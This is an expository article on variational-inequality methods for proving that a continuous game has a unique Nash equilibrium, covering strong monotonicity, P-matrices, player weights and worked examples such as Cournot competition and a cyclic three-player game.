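# Testing whether a game has a unique equilibrium: variational inequalities, strong monotonicity and P-matrices

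## Writing a game as a variational inequality

Game theory studies situations in which several decision-makers, called players, each make a choice, and the outcome for each depends on all the choices. In many games in economics and engineering, the choice is a quantity on a continuous scale, such as how much a firm produces, how much power a radio transmitter uses, or how much effort a farmer puts into trying a new seed. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a profile of choices (one per player) from which no player can lower their own cost by changing only their own choice. A game may have no Nash equilibrium, one, several, or a continuum of them. If it has exactly one, the model gives a single prediction, and an analyst can ask how that prediction moves when a price or a tax changes. If it has several, the model alone does not determine which choices the players will make.

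Finding every equilibrium by hand is practical only in tiny games. For larger games, some tests can establish uniqueness from a matrix of derivatives without first computing an equilibrium. These tests use the theory of variational inequalities, which Hartman and Stampacchia developed in the 1960s for partial differential equations in mechanics. Nagurney (2017) dates the breakthrough for problems with finitely many variables to Dafermos's 1980 work on traffic networks. Before then, Rosen (1965) had given conditions for a single equilibrium in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. *Foundations of Variational Inequalities* (Sakos, 2025) credits Bensoussan (1974) with the theorem that turns a game into a variational inequality.

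### Players, costs and best replies

The game has n players, numbered 1 to n. Player i picks a strategy xᵢ, which may be one number or a list of several, from a strategy set Xᵢ. A profile x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists every player's strategy, X is the set of all profiles with each xᵢ in Xᵢ, and x₋ᵢ denotes the strategies of everyone except i. Player i wants to minimize the cost fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

Two assumptions carry most of the theory. Each Xᵢ is non-empty, closed and convex, so that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Each fᵢ is continuously differentiable, and convex in xᵢ whenever the others' choices stay fixed. (The convexity concerns a player's own choice only. How a cost varies with other people's choices can be as crooked as one likes, provided it is smooth.)

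A best reply of player i to x₋ᵢ is a choice in Xᵢ that minimises fᵢ when the other players choose x₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices.

Sakos works through a small example of Cournot competition, a model in which firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. Two firms each produce at a cost of 2 per unit, and the price is 14 minus total output. Firm 1's profit is x₁(14 − x₁ − x₂) − 2x₁, so it minimises the cost function x₁² + x₁x₂ − 12x₁, which is the negative of its profit. Its best reply is max(0, (12 − x₂)/2), and firm 2's is max(0, (12 − x₁)/2). The only pair of quantities that are best replies to each other is (4, 4).

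### The gradient map and the interaction matrix

The derivative of player i's cost with respect to player i's own choice is that player's marginal cost. Stack these derivatives, one block per player, and the result is the gradient map F:

F(x) = (∇₁f₁(x), …, ∇ₙfₙ(x)).

F is generally not the gradient of a single function, since each block comes from a different player's cost. For the two firms, F(x) = (2x₁ + x₂ − 12, x₁ + 2x₂ − 12).

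The derivative of F is the interaction matrix A, whose entry (i, j) is the rate at which player i's marginal cost rises as player j chooses more. The firms' matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). A game is called linear-quadratic if costs are quadratic and the players' choices interact only through products. A is then the same at every profile, and F(x) = Ax − a, where a is a vector of constants called the intercepts. For the firms, a = (12, 12). With other costs, A varies from profile to profile, and any test has to hold across all of X.

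A positive off-diagonal entry means that an increase in xⱼ raises player i's marginal cost and so lowers, or at least does not raise, i's best reply. A game has strategic substitutes if no off-diagonal entry is negative. It has strategic complements if none is positive, in which case an increase in one player's choice never lowers another's best reply. The diagonal entries are the second derivatives of each player's cost in their own choice, and they are nonnegative because each cost is convex in that choice.

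Names and sign conventions vary across the literature. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) notes that F is sometimes called the "game Jacobian", although A is the Jacobian matrix of F in the ordinary sense. Sakos calls F the pseudo-gradient. The differences in sign are more dangerous. Here players minimise costs, and the good conditions on A are stated with the word "positive". Authors whose players maximise payoffs often use the payoff gradient, which is −F, and write "negative definite" where a cost-minimiser writes "positive definite". The mathematics is identical, but a test copied from one convention into the other gives the wrong answer.

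### The variational inequality

For a set X and a map F, the variational inequality is the problem of finding an x in X such that

F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X,

where the dot is the inner product: multiply matching coordinates and add up. If X is the whole space, this reduces to the equation F(x) = 0, because y = x − F(x) is then an allowed choice and would make the left side negative unless F(x) vanishes. The inequality earns its keep at boundaries.

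If each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit, possibly infinite, then X is a box. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) proves for boxes with finite limits that the single inequality splits into one condition per coordinate, and the same argument works when a limit is infinite. In terms of costs, the condition for coordinate i is that either Fᵢ(x) = 0, or xᵢ is at its lower limit and Fᵢ(x) ≥ 0, or xᵢ is at its upper limit and Fᵢ(x) ≤ 0. For instance, if both Cournot firms have a capacity of 3, each marginal cost at (3, 3) is 6 + 3 − 12 = −3, so each firm would like to produce more but cannot. That profile solves the variational inequality, though F is not zero there.

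Under the two assumptions above, the Nash equilibria of the game are exactly the solutions of the variational inequality. Everything else depends on this theorem. *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games* (Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues, 2012) derives it from the first-order condition for a convex minimisation problem and the fact that the players' strategy sets are separate.

**From equilibrium to inequality.** Let x be a Nash equilibrium and let yᵢ be any strategy in Xᵢ for player i. Since Xᵢ is convex, player i can move a fraction t of the way from xᵢ to yᵢ, for any t between 0 and 1, and stay in Xᵢ. Because x is an equilibrium, none of these moves lowers player i's cost, so the slope of the cost as a function of t is at least zero at t = 0. By the chain rule, that slope is Fᵢ(x)·(yᵢ − xᵢ). Summing over the players gives F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X.

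**From inequality to equilibrium.** Let x solve the variational inequality. Take a y that differs from x only in player i's block. It belongs to X because the strategy sets are separate, and every term of the inner product except player i's disappears, which leaves Fᵢ(x)·(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0. Now convexity comes in. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so

fᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ fᵢ(x) + Fᵢ(x)·(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ fᵢ(x).

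Player i gains nothing by switching to yᵢ. The player and the alternative were arbitrary, so x is a Nash equilibrium.

The equivalence between Nash equilibria and solutions of the variational inequality also requires that each player's strategy set not depend on the other players' choices. Suppose two players have costs −x₁ and −2x₂, with non-negative choices and a shared limit x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Both want more, but neither can take more alone once the limit is reached, so every point of the segment x₁ + x₂ = 1 is an equilibrium. The variational inequality has only one solution, (0, 1), which is an equilibrium, but it misses the rest. We could therefore prove that it has one solution and still know little about how many equilibria the game has. Rosen allowed for such shared constraints.

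### What a solution means without convex costs

Sakos points out that the first half of the proof does not use convexity of the costs. Every Nash equilibrium of a smooth game on convex strategy sets therefore solves the variational inequality, even when the costs are not convex. The converse fails without convex costs, because a solution is then only guaranteed to be a quasi-Nash equilibrium, a profile at which each player's first-order condition holds.

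Pang and Scutari introduced the quasi-Nash equilibrium in *Joint Sensing and Power Allocation in Nonconvex Cognitive Radio Games* (2012). They study a wireless problem in which unlicensed users jointly choose how long to listen for a free channel, where to set their detection thresholds and how to spread their power. The users' problems are not convex, and a Nash equilibrium may not exist. However, their games do have a profile that satisfies all the users' stationarity conditions together. They chose the prefix "quasi" because any Nash equilibrium must be such a profile under mild conditions on the constraints. Other authors use "first-order Nash equilibrium" or "game-stationary equilibrium" for much the same thing. The definition in *Equilibrium Invariance, Proximality, and Surrogation* (2026) also covers costs with kinks by using directional derivatives instead of gradients.

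A quasi-Nash equilibrium can be far from a Nash equilibrium, as in a game that Kosohorská and colleagues use as a counterexample. Two players choose numbers between 0 and 1. Player 1 wants the squared distance (x₁ − x₂)² to be large and player 2 wants it to be small. If each player's objective is written as a cost to minimize, F(x) = (−2(x₁ − x₂), −2(x₁ − x₂)), which is zero wherever x₁ = x₂, so every point on that line solves the variational inequality. There are no other solutions, because off the line both entries of F have the same sign, and a solution would then need both players at the same end of the interval, where x₁ = x₂. At every point in this continuum of solutions, player 1 is making the worst possible choice, since the distance is zero. The game has no Nash equilibrium in which players pick definite numbers, not even a local one that only has to withstand small deviations.

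The possibility that a solution is not a Nash equilibrium matters less when testing for uniqueness, because some of the standard matrix conditions rule it out. *Existence of Solutions for Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games* (Arefizadeh and Nedić, 2026) proves that these conditions force each cost to be strongly convex in the player's own choice, so every solution is a Nash equilibrium. When each player chooses a single number, this follows because the conditions require A to have a positive diagonal, which holds the second derivatives of each player's cost with respect to that player's own choice.

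### Non-negative choices and a game with three equilibria

In a linear-quadratic game where each player picks one number and the only limit is xᵢ ≥ 0, the coordinate conditions become especially simple. Either xᵢ > 0 and Fᵢ(x) = 0, or xᵢ = 0 and Fᵢ(x) ≥ 0. Write w for F(x) = Ax − a. Then x is an equilibrium exactly when

w = Ax − a, x ≥ 0, w ≥ 0 and w·x = 0.

The last condition says that a sum of non-negative products is zero, so every product must be zero, which means that for each player at least one of xᵢ and wᵢ is zero. These conditions form a linear complementarity problem, and mathematicians know a great deal about which matrices A give it exactly one solution.

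*Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) derives the same form from the best replies. In its games, each agent's benefit is a concave function of the total of their own effort and a weighted sum of their neighbours' efforts, and effort has a constant marginal cost. The best reply is max(0, q̄ᵢ − Σ gᵢⱼxⱼ), where gᵢⱼ is the weight on neighbour j and q̄ᵢ is the total at which marginal benefit equals marginal cost. If G is the matrix of weights and I is the identity matrix, the equilibria solve the complementarity problem with A = I + G and a = q̄. The best replies must be linear until they reach zero, but the benefit function need not be quadratic, so the form applies more widely than the label "linear-quadratic" suggests.

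One of their examples has two players and weights of 2. Each player wants a total of 1, and a unit of the other's effort counts double, so the best replies are

x₁ = max(0, 1 − 2x₂) and x₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x₁).

The quadratic cost ½xᵢ² + (2xⱼ − 1)xᵢ gives the same replies, with A having rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) and a = (1, 1). There are four cases, according to who is active:

- If both players are active, then x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 and 2x₁ + x₂ = 1, which gives (1/3, 1/3).
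- If only player 1 is active, then x₁ = 1. Player 2's marginal cost at zero is 2 − 1 = 1, which is not negative, so player 2 is content to stay there, and (1, 0) is an equilibrium.
- If only player 2 is active, the same calculation with the names exchanged gives (0, 1).
- If neither is active, both marginal costs are −1 and both players want to start. That is no equilibrium.

So the game has three equilibria. In one the players share the work, and in each of the other two a single player does all of it. This happens even though each player has a convex cost, a convex strategy set and a single best reply to anything the other does. The extra equilibria come from how the players react to each other. If both players start at 1/3 and player 1 does a small amount ε more, player 2 then wants to do 2ε less than 1/3. Player 1 responds by doing 4ε more than 1/3, and the gap widens until one of them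 does no work.

With weights of 1/2 instead of 2, the feedback dies out. Checking the same four cases then leaves (2/3, 2/3) as the only equilibrium, since a player facing someone who does 1 unit still wants to add half a unit. The two games differ only in the off-diagonal entries of A, which is why a test for uniqueness uses those entries. Listing cases cannot replace such a test in larger games, because with 30 players there are more than a billion combinations of active and inactive players.

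### Existence is a separate matter

Proving that a game has exactly one equilibrium requires showing that it has at least one and that it has at most one, and the arguments for these have little in common.

The classical way to prove existence is with a fixed-point theorem. A profile x solves the variational inequality exactly when x = Π(x − F(x)), where Π sends a point to the nearest point of X. This means that if the players move from x against their marginal costs and then go to the nearest point of X, they end up back at x. If the strategy sets are compact (closed and bounded), x ↦ Π(x − F(x)) is a continuous map from the compact convex set X into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Kosohorská and colleagues give this argument, which does not require convex costs. The fixed point is in general a quasi-Nash equilibrium, and it is a Nash equilibrium if the costs are convex.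 Sakos proves the convex case by Debreu's 1952 method, which applies Kakutani's theorem to the best replies.

Neither proof establishes the number of fixed points. If efforts are restricted to between 0 and 1, the game with weights of 2 satisfies every hypothesis and still has all three equilibria.

An equilibrium may not exist when the strategy sets are unbounded. For example, if both weights are −2, the players' efforts are complements, with best replies 1 + 2x₂ and 1 + 2x₁. The two equations hold together only at (−1, −1), which is outside the allowed range, so there is no equilibrium. Within that range, the players keep responding to each other with larger efforts, without limit. Capping effort at M would give an equilibrium at (M, M). When efforts are substitutes, with non-negative weights and intercepts, no player wants to exceed their own intercept. The sets are therefore effectively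 bounded, and Naghizadeh and Liu show that an equilibrium always exists.

Conditions that guarantee at most one equilibrium can likewise hold in a game that has none. For example, suppose a single player has cost e^(−x) with x ≥ 0. The cost is strictly convex, so it can't have two different minimisers, but it keeps falling as x grows, so it has no minimiser. Scutari and colleagues therefore separate the two kinds of result. Weaker conditions on F guarantee at most one equilibrium, and exactly one if the strategy sets are also bounded. Stronger, uniform versions guarantee exactly one without bounded sets.

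### Minors, eigenvalues and positive definiteness

The tests' conditions on A use three ideas from linear algebra. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), from the game with three equilibria, is enough to introduce all three.

A principal submatrix keeps only the rows and columns of some chosen players. It describes how those players affect one another while the other players' strategies stay fixed. Its determinant is a principal minor. The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s) is ps − qr, so the example has three principal minors: 1 for player 1 alone, 1 for player 2 alone, and 1·1 − 2·2 = −3 for the pair. A P-matrix is a matrix whose principal minors are all positive, so the −3 rules out the example.

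An eigenvalue of a matrix A is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Av = λv. The matrix only scales v, and also reverses its direction if λ is negative. Here A sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, −1) to (−1, 1), so its eigenvalues are 3 and −1.

A matrix A is positive definite if v·Av > 0 for every non-zero v. In a game, v is a joint change in the players' choices and Av is the resulting change in their marginal costs. Positive definiteness then means that, on balance across the players, marginal costs move in the same direction as choices, which discourages any joint change. For v = (1, −1), where one player does more and the other less, v·Av = −2, so the matrix is not positive definite. This is the same direction in which the players' choices drift apart when they start from (1/3, 1/3).

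A symmetric matrix like this one is positive definite exactly when all its eigenvalues are positive, and exactly when it is a P-matrix. Symmetry also means that F is the gradient of U(x) = ½x·Ax − a·x, so this is a potential game and the variational inequality is the first-order condition for minimising U. Parise and Ozdaglar describe the variational inequality as a generalisation of this approach to games for which no such U exists. In the example, U equals −1/3 at the shared-work equilibrium (1/3, 1/3), which is a saddle point, and −1/2 at each of the other two equilibria, which are minima.

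A positive definite matrix is always a P-matrix, but a P-matrix need not be positive definite if it is not symmetric, and interactions in games are often asymmetric. Scutari and colleagues give a two-player game whose matrix A has rows (1, 4) and (−1/8, 1). Its principal minors are 1, 1 and 1 + 4/8 = 3/2, all positive, so A is a P-matrix. It is not positive definite, because v = (1, −1) gives v·Av = 1 − 4 + 1/8 + 1 = −15/8. The eigenvalues of A don't show this, since they are 1 ± 0.71i and have positive real part. A non-symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when its symmetric part, the average of the matrix and its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged), has only positive eigenvalues. Here the symmetric part has 1 on the diagonal and 31/16 off it, so its eigenvalues are 47/16 and −15/16.

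### The cyclic game

One game will go through every test in turn. Three players stand in a ring, and each responds only to the player before: player 2 to player 1, player 3 to player 2, and player 1 to player 3. Each chooses a number xᵢ ≥ 0 at the cost

½xᵢ² + (c·xᵢ₋₁ − aᵢ)xᵢ,

where x₀ means x₃. The marginal cost is xᵢ + c·xᵢ₋₁ − aᵢ, and the best reply is max(0, aᵢ − c·xᵢ₋₁). The interaction matrix therefore has rows (1, 0, c), (c, 1, 0) and (0, c, 1). In short, A = I + cP, where P is the cyclic permutation matrix with rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which shifts everyone's choice one place around the ring.

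The parameter c sets the strength and kind of interaction. The choices are strategic substitutes when c is positive and complements when it is negative. At c = 0 the players ignore one another. Unless c is zero, the matrix is not symmetric, because player 2 reacts to player 1 but player 1 does not react to player 2. No function U is then available, so the variational inequality is needed. For c ≥ 0 and non-negative intercepts, an equilibrium exists by the argument for substitutes. For negative c, the players can drive each other's choices up, and an equilibrium may not exist.

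A ring of two players with c = 2 and intercepts of 1 is the game with three equilibria. With three players, intercepts of 1 and any c above −1, everyone choosing 1/(1 + c) is an equilibrium, which at c = 2 is again one third each. We still need to find the values of c for which this is the ring's only equilibrium.

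## Testing for strong monotonicity

The oldest general test for a single equilibrium compares the players' marginal costs at two different profiles. Rosen stated it for players who maximise payoffs and called it diagonal strict concavity. In terms of costs, the condition is

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) > 0 for every two different profiles x and y in X.

For one player who picks one number, this means marginal cost always rises with the choice. With more players, a player's marginal cost may fall while their own choice rises, as long as the sum over all players of the change in choice times the change in marginal cost is positive.

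The condition rules out two distinct equilibria. If x and y are both equilibria, the variational inequality at x, with y as the alternative, gives F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0. At y, with x as the alternative, it gives F(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0. Adding the two gives (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≤ 0, which the condition allows only if x = y. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) proves uniqueness with the same argument. Rosen assumed bounded strategy sets, but *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) points out that his proof also works on unbounded sets, provided an equilibrium exists.

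Like the matrix conditions in the first section, Rosen's condition removes the need to check convexity separately, because it implies that each player's cost is strictly convex in that player's own choice. Ui (2015) states this as a lemma in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*.

### Monotone, strictly monotone and strongly monotone

Rosen's inequality has a weaker and a stronger version. Here μ is a fixed positive number and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between x and y.

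| Property of F | (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) when x ≠ y | Equilibria when X is closed and convex |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | at least 0 | a convex set, possibly empty |
| Strictly monotone | greater than 0 | at most one |
| Strongly monotone | at least μ‖x − y‖² | exactly one |

The first row follows from another way of writing the variational inequality. If F is continuous and monotone, x is a solution exactly when F(y)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X, with F evaluated at y instead of x. If x is a solution, monotonicity gives F(y)·(y − x) ≥ F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0. The converse follows by applying the new inequality to points a small fraction of the way from x to y and letting that fraction shrink to zero. For each fixed y, the new inequality is linear in x, so the points that satisfy it form a half-space. The solution set is the intersection of X with all these half-spaces, so it is convex. A monotone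 game can therefore have no equilibrium, exactly one, or infinitely many.

*Networks in Conflict* (Xu, Zenou and Zhou, 2019) gives a monotone game with a continuum of equilibria. Three players fight three battles, one for each pair, and each battle is worth 1. A player's chance of winning a battle is their share of the effort put into it. Players 1 and 3 have one unit of effort each, player 2 has K units, and effort is free up to these limits. If K is above 8, players 1 and 3 put all their effort into fighting each other, while player 2 puts at least 4 units into each of the other two battles and wins both unopposed. Player 1 gains nothing by moving effort to the battle with player 2, because a little more effort against player 3 raises the chance of winning at a rate of 1/4, while a first bit of effort against z units from player 2 raises it at a rate of 1/z, which is no higher when z is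 at least 4. The same holds for player 3. Every such allocation is an equilibrium, and these allocations fill a triangle.

With K below 8 there is only one equilibrium, in which players 1 and 3 fight in all their battles. Xu and colleagues can prove this even though F is not strictly monotone on the whole strategy set. In their games, the strict inequality holds for two profiles if at least one of them has two or more active players in every battle. The proof by contradiction applies the inequality only to pairs of equilibria, so finding one such equilibrium excludes all others.

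Strict monotonicity alone does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The first section's one-player game with cost e^(−x) on x ≥ 0 has none, although F(x) = −e^(−x) is strictly monotone. The slope of F, e^(−x), is positive everywhere but has no positive lower bound.

Strong monotonicity supplies that lower bound, and existence follows. Take any profile z in X, and let x be another at distance d from it. Then

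F(x)·(x − z) ≥ F(z)·(x − z) + μd² ≥ μd² − ‖F(z)‖d,

which is positive once d exceeds ‖F(z)‖/μ. An equilibrium must satisfy F(x)·(z − x) ≥ 0, so none lies further from z than that. Now restrict X to the points within some slightly larger distance of z. The restricted set is compact, so the variational inequality has a solution on it by Brouwer's theorem. The same bound keeps the solution away from the artificial limit, and a small step from it towards any point of X stays in the restricted set. It therefore solves the original problem as well. The bound is useful in its own right, since it turns any guess z into a region that must contain the equilibrium.

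### From pairs of profiles to one matrix

The inequality cannot be checked for every pair of profiles, but derivatives reduce it to a condition at each single profile. Let v = x − y. Along the segment from y to x, F changes at the rate Av, so (F(x) − F(y))·v is the average of v·Av over the segment. Replacing A by its transpose does not change v·Av, so v·Av = v·Sv, where S = (A + Aᵀ)/2 is the symmetric part of A. The smallest value of v·Sv over all v of length 1 is the smallest eigenvalue of S.

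The test is therefore to find the smallest eigenvalue of S at each profile in the strategy set X. If it never drops below some μ > 0, F is strongly monotone with that μ, and the converse holds if X has an interior. If it is positive at every profile but has no positive lower bound, F is strictly monotone, and if it is never negative, F is monotone. F can also be strictly monotone when the smallest eigenvalue is zero at some profile. For example, a single player with cost x⁴ has F(x) = 4x³, which is strictly increasing although its slope is zero at x = 0.

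In a linear-quadratic game A is constant, so one eigenvalue calculation is enough, and positive definiteness already gives strong monotonicity. Linear Cournot competition is the standard example. Let n firms face the price p − b·(total output), with b > 0 and constant unit costs. Each firm's marginal cost rises by 2b when its own output rises by one unit and by b when a rival's does. Hence A = b(I + 11ᵀ), where 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones, and

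v·Av = b(‖v‖² + (v₁ + … + vₙ)²) ≥ b‖v‖².

So the game is strongly monotone with μ = b for any number of firms, even though with more than three firms the rivals' combined effect on a firm's marginal cost exceeds the effect of its own output. Unit costs may differ between firms, since they enter only the intercepts.

If A varies, a bound can stand in for the whole family of matrices. Bracale and Michailidis (2026), in *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities*, study consumers who influence one another's purchases linearly, while each consumer's own cost hᵢ(xᵢ) may curve in many ways. If the second derivative of hᵢ never falls below μᵢ, it is enough to check that

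D − δ(G + Gᵀ)/2

is positive definite, where D has the μᵢ on its diagonal, G lists the influences and δ scales them. One of their cases is a logit model, in which xᵢ is a probability of buying and hᵢ(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x). Its second derivative, 1/x + 1/(1 − x), is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 4, so D = 4I.

### Giving the players weights

The matrix test can fail just because of the units used to measure the players' costs. Multiplying one player's cost by 15 doesn't change that player's best replies, but it multiplies a row of A by 15 and can change the sign of an eigenvalue of S. Rosen therefore allowed a positive weight on each player's cost.

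Because the strategy sets are separate, the variational inequality splits into one inequality per player, Fᵢ(x)·(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every yᵢ in Xᵢ, and multiplying each by a positive factor does not affect whether it holds. If H is a diagonal matrix with a positive weight for each player, HF and F therefore have the same solutions, and an analyst can test HA instead of A. Uniqueness follows if at least one choice of weights passes. (Under a shared constraint, the inequality no longer splits, and weights can change the solution.) Ui states more generally that it is enough for some other game with the same best replies to pass.

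The matrix A with rows (1, 3) and (0.2, 1) fails the unweighted test because its symmetric part, with 1 on the diagonal and 1.6 off it, has eigenvalues 2.6 and −0.6. It passes with a weight of 15 for player 2. HA then has rows (1, 3) and (3, 15), and this symmetric matrix has eigenvalues of about 0.38 and 15.6, so the game has exactly one equilibrium. Any weight between about 3.4 and 66.6 works.

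With two players who each choose one number, a short calculation shows whether suitable weights exist. We scale the rows so that the diagonal entries are 1, and call the other entries p and q. If p and q have the same sign, the best weight for player 2 is p/q, and it works exactly when pq < 1. If they have opposite signs, the weight −p/q makes the off-diagonal entries of S zero, so the test always passes. For example, the first section's matrix with rows (1, 4) and (−1/8, 1) was not positive definite, but a weight of 32 on player 2 makes S diagonal, with entries 1 and 32. In the game with three equilibria, pq = 4, so no weights work.

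Sharma (2025), in *Small-Gain Nash*, uses weights when only bounds on the derivatives are available. The method uses a lower bound μᵢ on the curvature of each player's own cost and, for each pair, an upper bound Lᵢⱼ on the strength of j's effect on i's marginal cost. Given a positive weight wᵢ for each player, these bounds form a matrix with 2wᵢμᵢ on the diagonal and −(wᵢLᵢⱼ + wⱼLⱼᵢ) off it. If some choice of weights makes this matrix positive definite, and the bounds hold on the whole strategy set, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Sharma's main example has unit curvatures and couplings of 10 and 0.05. The smallest eigenvalue of S is about −4.03, but with player 2 weighted 200 times as heavily as player 1, the game is strongly monotone in the weighted geometry with a constant of about 0.29. The numbers are the same in a version where each player picks 32 quantities. The constant also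 gives a step size, about 0.20, below which simple gradient steps are certain to converge.

Sharma describes the small-gain condition as sufficient but not necessary. It is too strict because it uses only the sizes of the couplings and ignores their signs. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (−10, 1) passes the exact test because its symmetric part is the identity, but it fails the small-gain test under every weighting because both couplings have size 10. Linear Cournot competition also fails the small-gain test when there are three or more firms.

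Bracale and Michailidis compare the symmetrised test with a contraction condition, which also ignores signs. The contraction condition requires that when the size of each coupling is divided by the player's own curvature, every eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Neither condition implies the other in general. The matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0.2, 1) meets the contraction condition but fails the unweighted test. Cournot competition with three or more firms passes the unweighted test without being a contraction. When each player picks one number, every game that meets the contraction condition also passes the symmetrised test for some weights, but the converse still fails.

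### Conditions on the costs themselves

Sometimes the test requires checking only the shape of the cost functions, without computing eigenvalues. *A Note on Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points* (Goodman, 1980) gives such conditions. Stated in terms of costs, they require each player's cost to be strictly convex in their own choice and concave in the other players' choices, and some positively weighted sum of all the costs to be convex in the whole profile.

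To see why they work, take equal weights and let Hᵢ be the matrix of second derivatives of player i's cost in everyone's choices. Let Dᵢ keep only the part of Hᵢ that concerns i's own choice, and let Nᵢ keep only the part that concerns the others. Row i of A is row i of Hᵢ, so A + Aᵀ counts the own part twice, the mixed part once and the others' part not at all. Adding up over the players,

A + Aᵀ = ΣHᵢ + ΣDᵢ − ΣNᵢ.

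Convexity of the total cost makes the first sum positive semidefinite (its quadratic form is never negative), and concavity in the others' choices makes −ΣNᵢ positive semidefinite too. If each player's own curvature is positive, ΣDᵢ is positive definite, and so is the sum of all three terms. For the Cournot firms, the three terms are 2b·11ᵀ, 2bI and zero, which gives the formula for A again.

Xu and colleagues decompose their contests in the same way and credit Goodman for the idea. In a single battle with linear effort costs, the chances of winning always add up to 1, so the total cost is linear, and each player's cost is concave in the rivals' efforts. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) describes a related class of games that goes back to Arrow and Hurwicz. In these games, the payoff of every group of players is concave in the group's own actions and convex in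 everyone else's. The strict version of that property also implies Rosen's condition. Zero-sum games have a similar structure, but without strictness they may have a convex set of equilibria.

In some games no weights work although there is only one equilibrium. Altman and colleagues study a scheme that divides a resource such as bandwidth in proportion to the players' bids. In the simplest case there are two bidders, each of whom values the whole resource at 1 and any share in proportion, so player 1's cost is b₁ − b₁/(b₁ + b₂). If player 2 bids nothing, player 1 gets everything with any positive bid, so the marginal cost of bidding is 1 at every such bid. The corresponding diagonal entry of A is then zero, and HA cannot be positive definite for any H. Altman and colleagues leave open whether Rosen's original inequality could still hold for some weights, but it fails for all of them because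 the inner product for the profiles (1, 0) and (2, 0) is always zero.

The paper's remedy is to compare shares instead of bids. Let T be the total bid and βᵢ = bᵢ/T player i's share. The generalised condition replaces x − y with the difference in shares, and F with T·F. The argument about two equilibria still works, because multiplying a marginal cost by a positive number does not change its sign. If player i values a share βᵢ at Uᵢ(βᵢ), the scaled marginal cost is T − Uᵢ′(βᵢ)(1 − βᵢ). The T terms cancel in the sum over players, since the shares add up to 1 in both profiles. For concave, increasing Uᵢ, the remaining part rises strictly with the share, so all equilibria have the same shares. The first-order condition of any active bidder then fixes the total. In the simplest case, each player bids 1/4 and receives half.

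### Potential games as the symmetric case

If A is symmetric at every profile, as in the first section's symmetric example, the game has a potential U. S then equals A, which is the matrix of second derivatives of U, so testing for strong monotonicity means testing whether U is strongly convex. If it is, the unique equilibrium is the point of X where U is smallest. Parise and Ozdaglar describe games with a strongly convex potential as a subclass of strongly monotone games. Linear Cournot competition belongs to this subclass, although each firm maximises only its own profit.

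Weights can also make the matrix symmetric. A weight of 15 on player 2 does this for the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0.2, 1), so that game has a potential once player 2's cost is multiplied by 15.

Any matrix A is the sum of its symmetric part S and its antisymmetric part K = (A − Aᵀ)/2. In a linear-quadratic game, S describes a potential game, and K describes the interactions that prevent the full game from having a potential. In these interactions, one player's marginal cost rises as much as the other's falls. Because v·Kv = 0 for every v, the matrix test depends only on S, so the interactions in K can be arbitrarily strong without changing the result.

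*Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs* (2025) applies Rosen's test to games that nearly have a potential. A matrix Σ limits how much the derivatives of the players' weighted payoff gradients may differ from the second derivatives of the potential. The equilibrium is unique if the potential is strongly concave with a constant greater than the largest singular value of Σ (the most by which Σ can stretch a vector). Players who adjust along their weighted gradients then approach it exponentially fast.

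### Players with private information

In many applications the players know different things when they choose. For example, a firm knows its own costs better than its rivals' costs. In such a game, the state of the world is random, each player sees a private signal, and a strategy is a rule that assigns a choice to every signal. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies in which no player can lower their expected cost by changing only their own strategy. The unknowns are therefore functions, even with two players.

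Ui proves that the matrix test also works for Bayesian games. If S is positive definite at every profile in every state, there is at most one Bayesian Nash equilibrium, up to differences that have probability zero. If a single positive number bounds the smallest eigenvalue of S from below across all profiles and states, there is exactly one. The proof uses the two inequalities from the start of this section, replacing the inner products with their expected values. The test doesn't involve the signals, so an analyst who knows A in every state can establish uniqueness without knowing who observes what.

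Earlier results of this type began with Radner's 1962 work on teams, whose members share one payoff function, and extended only to games with a potential. Ui shows that symmetry is unnecessary. This matters for a model by Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat (2015), in which each player wants to be close both to a private target and to the other players, to unequal degrees. They had found exactly one equilibrium in which choices are linear in the signals, but whether non-linear ones existed was an open question. After rescaling, A = I − W, where W holds the relative weights that players put on one another, and Ui's theorem rules out other equilibria if A is positive definite. Player weights extend this result to more cases. If every player cares at least a little about their own target, each row of W sums to less than 1, so the contraction condition holds and some player weights always pass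 the test.

Ui's theorem also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a profile at random and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and no player gains by disobeying. If a game has no private information and its F is strictly monotone, it has no correlated equilibrium apart from its Nash equilibrium.

### The cyclic game

For the three players in a ring, A = I + cP, and the symmetric part of A has 1 on the diagonal and c/2 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 1 + c, for the direction in which all three players change by the same amount, and 1 − c/2, for every direction in which their changes add up to zero. Both are positive when c lies strictly between −1 and 2, so the game is then strongly monotone and has exactly one equilibrium, whatever the intercepts.

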